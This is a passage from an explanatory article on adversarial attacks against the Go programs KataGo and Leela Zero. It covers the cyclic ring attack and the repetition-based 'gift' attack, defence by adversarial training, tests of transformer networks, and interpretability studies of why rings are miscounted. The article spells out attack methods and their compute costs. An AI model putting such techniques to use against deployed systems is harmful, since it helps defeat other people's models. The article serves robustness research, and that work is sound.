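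Without search, KataGo made a serious error in at least one altered position from 92% of the games. With 50 visits, it did so in 68% of a smaller set of 19 games. (The abstract gives 58% for this result, but in the paper's table that is the rate for misleading KataGo's estimate of who is winning.)

Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could confirm all of the program's errors when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search.

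Wang and colleagues point out that nobody could use these positions to win a game. An attacker would have to choose some of KataGo's moves, and anyone who could do that could simply make KataGo play terribly. Lan and colleagues accept that they cannot lead a program into the positions they found. Their method is also unlikely to find a weakness like the cyclic one. It uses KataGo with 800 visits as the judge, helped only by a hint about which move was best before the stones were added, and KataGo misjudges rings even with far more search.

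The researchers noticed from the errors that the programs seemed to depend too much on which move had been played last. To test this, they had KataGo's network evaluate each position twice, with the recent moves in a different order the second time, and averaged the two sets of move probabilities. In the same 19 games, the success rate of the attack without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The explanation, which came from comparing inputs with outputs, was correct but incomplete, since most of the errors remained.

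### Training KataGo to resist

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack. He picked out positions with rings from the adversary's games and added variations by hand, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from these positions.

This tiny share was enough to stop the original adversary. Against the network of May 2023, the adversary won 5.9% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo had 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, using about half as much computing again as the original attack. The retrained adversary won 47% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but it now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner.

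Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later networks. Wu had kept adding positions as players found new kinds of ring, and in February 2024 he added some from the team's latest adversaries. The researchers also tried a more thorough defence of their own, alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and the adversary against the improved KataGo for nine rounds. The table shows how the best cyclic adversary did against each network.

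| Network | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the network's | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of alternating training | 26% | 59% | 42% |

All three win rates at 4,096 visits are well below the original 97.3%, so the defences made the attack harder. KataGo did not necessarily become easier to beat between December and May, because each network faced a different adversary, and the second adversary may have been better trained.

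Adapting the original adversary to beat the May 2024 network took only about 8% of the computing used to train KataGo since the defence began. This comparison overstates the attackers' advantage, since nearly all of KataGo's training in that period was on ordinary games. But an attacker needs only one working method, while the defence has to cover every kind of ring.

In the alternating training, each new version of KataGo, using a modest amount of search, learned to beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. The next adversary then usually found another ring that worked, with a slightly different size or position or a different group inside it. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against, because the answer is always to capture the stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. The networks seem to have learned something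 narrower than this general rule. Finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limits how many rounds anyone can run.

The training also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network beat the final defended one in 66% of games.

Tseng and colleagues found one attack that does not involve rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, in a position where it would normally capture one in return. But the adversary arranges the game so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives the forbidden moves as input. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network with 512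 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

A person can also beat the defended networks. The team's website includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played without search.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. According to the website for KataGo's public training run, outside contributors gave the project two strong new networks in March and April 2026. In August, the project began moving its self-play to transformers, the type of network that Leela uses. By November, the highest-rated network in the run was a transformer, and volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games since the run began in 2020.

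No one appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary. The May 2024 network is therefore the most recent one known to lose to such an attack, and KataGo's current robustness is unknown. The ratings on the project's website don't measure it, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and such games did not reveal the cyclic weakness before 2022. The weakness may remain despite the change to transformers, since Tseng and colleagues trained their own transformer and beat it with a cyclic attack.

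A test would take fairly little computing to start. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took about 290 days of computing on one V100, in addition to the computing already spent on the adversary it was based on. Beating the newer networks may take more, especially if they are slower to run or if several more years of training on rings have made them harder to beat.

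## Could studying KataGo's internals have predicted the attack?

Nobody predicted the cyclic attack from KataGo's internals, and the research available in 2022 would probably not have led anyone to it. Researchers knew little about how Go networks work internally. They could use probes to find some familiar ideas in the activations, such as a group that is one move from capture, but none of this work pointed to ring-shaped groups.

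People had learned more from watching the programs play. Wang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of Go programs, drawing largely on discussions with KataGo's developer, David Wu. One weakness, close to the one the cyclic attack exploits, was that programs sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to run out of liberties. To fix this, KataGo counted liberties with ordinary code and gave the counts to the network as input, which could have made the problem look solved.

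Wu has since written that he saw four independently trained programs misjudge such positions "a long time ago". He doesn't say whether this was before the attack. Either way, he was looking at the programs' evaluations, not their activations.

### What a study of ladders could show

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how the Go program Leela Zero evaluates a tactic called a ladder. Haoxing Du published the study after the cyclic attack had become known, but she had not investigated the attack. She chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo receives information about ladders and liberties as input and so has less to learn.

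In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture some stones on every move, and the defender has only one way to avoid capture each time. The stones zigzag across the board until the defender runs out of room at the edge. If one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies on the path, the defender can connect to it and escape. The right move can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

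Du made 50 pairs of boards, with a breaker on one board in each pair and not on the other. On average, Leela Zero's policy gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. She then used activation patching, copying activations from the board with the breaker into a run on the board without it. The network has 40 layers of 256 channels, where a channel is a grid with one number for each point on the board. Copying channel 118 in the first five layers had 79.9% of the effect of a real breaker. Du measured this in log probability, so it would lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Copying the next most important channel had 15.7% of the effect.

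This shows where the network stores the information, but not how it computes it. Du traced the contents of channel 118 back to 154 combinations of layer and channel, which accounted for only 31.5% of the effect of a breaker. The channel also isn't specific to ladders, since its activations hardly changed when she moved a stone so that the ladder disappeared.

In another part of the study, Du predicted new behaviour from the weights. She found that Leela Zero calculates its score for passing mostly from the top row of one internal grid, with a small contribution from the third row from the bottom of another. She reasoned that a board with attractive moves on that third row should make passing more likely. She compared such a board with three that are equivalent under the rules of Go but oriented differently. As predicted, Leela Zero assigned passing two to three times as high a probability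 on the first board as on the others. The positions are artificial and an opponent would gain little from them, but few people would have expected this result from watching Leela Zero play.

The ladder method would have been less useful for discovering the weakness with rings, because the researcher has to choose a behaviour first. To study rings this way, someone would have to make boards with and without a ring. Running KataGo on those boards would have revealed the misjudgement before anyone looked at an activation.

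A full account of how a network counts liberties might have revealed the weakness without that hint. If researchers had seen that the network keeps no record of which stones it has already counted, they could have worked out that a ring would make it miscount. Du suggests studying liberty counting to explain the attack. In a February 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, she wrote that a rough explanation was "likely not that hard" to get. She also reported that a group working on a related problem had made little progress.

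### Counting the same stones twice

Wu gave the most detailed explanation of the failure in the same discussion. The KataGo networks that lost to the attack were convolutional. Each layer calculates new numbers for a point from the previous numbers at that point and its immediate neighbours, so information can cross the board only by passing from neighbour to neighbour. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone.

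In a line of four connected stones with one liberty each, the third stone receives a total of 2 from its left and 1 from its right. It adds its own liberty and gets 4, which is correct. The totals stop growing because the line has ends.

Because a ring of stones has no ends, a running total of liberties that travels around it in one direction can count the same liberties more than once. If 20 stones form a ring with six liberties, the total reaches 6 after 20 steps, when it has gone round once, and 12 after 40 steps, when it has gone round twice. A network that counts this way would rate the ring as much safer than it is.

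Small rings should cause no trouble, because they are common in games and a few layers can take in the whole shape. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training does little to push the network toward a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right.

His evidence came from editing positions and looking at KataGo's evaluations. When he broke the ring, the misjudgement went away, even if the group inside was still surrounded. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside it. These tests show that the ring matters, but they don't show that the network counts anything twice.

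The network may be miscounting eyes rather than liberties. KataGo receives liberty counts as input, so it should have less need to add them up. In a comment on Du's study, Wu recommended investigating eyes first, because they should give a clearer result. A group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counted part of an eye several times would predict with certainty that the ring was safe. Extra liberties would have a less definite effect, because their value depends on the groups nearby.

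### Activations with and without a ring

After finding the attack, Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo for the reason it worked, and they added the results to the fourth version of their paper. They made three pairs of positions, each with a complete ring on one board and a broken or unfinished ring on the other. The boards in a pair differed only in the colour of one or two stones, or in the location of one stone. The researchers chose changes that did not affect the best move or who was winning. In two pairs the ring was bound to be captured, and in the third it was safe. A fourth pair, the control, had a broken ring on both boards.

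They ran the network on these positions without search. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board between the complete ring and the broken one. Two showed this difference in all three pairs but not in the control. Given the same position, the network that had lost to the adversary and a later version trained on rings also differed in these two channels.

With so many channels, one could differ strikingly by chance, but the same channels are much less likely to stand out by chance in three pairs. Given the control, it is also unlikely that just any small change to the board would have this effect.

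But the channels may reflect the misjudgement without causing it. KataGo evaluates a complete ring very differently from a broken one, so any channel that carries its estimate of who is winning should differ too. This would explain why the difference covers the whole board and why it is fainter when the ring is safe. Researchers could check this with pairs of boards that KataGo evaluates differently for reasons unrelated to rings.

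Wang and colleagues also warn that these channels may not be the root cause, because the networks trained on rings clearly began to diverge from the older one at around layer 21. They did not intervene on the channels. The obvious next step would be to copy the two channels from the board with the broken ring into a run on the complete one, and check whether KataGo's output then reflects the danger.

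### A test with a different architecture

If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer should resist the attack, because its attention heads can link distant parts of the board in a single layer. Wu was unsure, writing that it "could go either way". Tseng and colleagues tested the prediction by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which is designed for images, in place of KataGo's convolutional layers.

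The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and outputs and trained the program by self-play. They began with a four-layer network, then moved to eight layers and then sixteen, training each larger network on games from the smaller ones before it started self-play. This took 563 days of computing on one V100. They estimate that, with 65,536 visits per move, the program was slightly stronger than the highest-rated human in history. It won two of three games against professionals.

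The transformer was still vulnerable. A version of the original cyclic adversary, retrained for the equivalent of 409 more days on one V100, won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, a weak player that had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer had 512 visits.

The retrained adversary also beat the transformer on 13 by 13 boards, and the transformer misjudged a ring that the researchers had made by hand on an 11 by 11 board. These results weaken the objection that sixteen layers may be too few to follow a ring around a full board, because a transformer with that limit should do better on small boards. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

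They also trained a convolutional network through similar self-play for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, which suggests that the two designs share a weakness. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at the same strength.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause, because a network without it can have the same weakness. They suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds rings. Wu's explanation could still be partly right, though. A transformer can also pass totals from neighbour to neighbour, and might learn to do so if this works in nearly all of its training games.

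Another experiment suggests that architecture does make some difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and compared it with a purely convolutional one on 24 games from the cyclic adversary. Their "attack probability" was 70.44% for the convolutional network and 23.91% for the mixed one. But these were fixed games, not games against an adversary trained to beat the mixed network. KataGo's defended networks also resisted the original adversary, then lost to retrained ones.

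These results also weaken the idea that self-play is to blame. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may matter more than whether the games came from self-play.

### Explanation and repair

No one appears to have published a tested account of how a network's computation produces the cyclic failure, or an attack on a game-playing program that was found by studying its network's internals. The closest case is Leela's forgotten puzzles, which researchers found by reading its middle layers, but these puzzles don't give an opponent a plan for winning games.

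Interpretability has not yet explained or repaired KataGo's failure. Its supporters could argue that these are its purposes, and that other methods can find failures. The best explanation came from Wu's knowledge of the architecture and his tests of the network's evaluations, and nobody appears to have confirmed it in the activations. None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested drew on an explanation of the network's internals. Wang and colleagues suggested layer 26 as a possible place to intervene, but no one seems to have tried intervening there.

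A correct explanation could help repair KataGo, because training on examples has taught it to handle particular rings instead of rings in general. To test Wu's account, researchers could look for a channel that tracks a group's eyes or liberties. If Wu is right, the channel's value should keep rising from layer to layer on a large ring, but level off when they break the ring. They could then overwrite that channel at one point on the ring, leaving the board unchanged. If KataGo then evaluated the group as in danger, this would be strong evidence for double counting and would show what a repair has to change.

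Researchers could also test this account without examining a network's internals. If it is right, a convolutional network with few layers should overrate short rings but not very long ones, because it would run out of layers before its running totals had gone all the way around a long ring.
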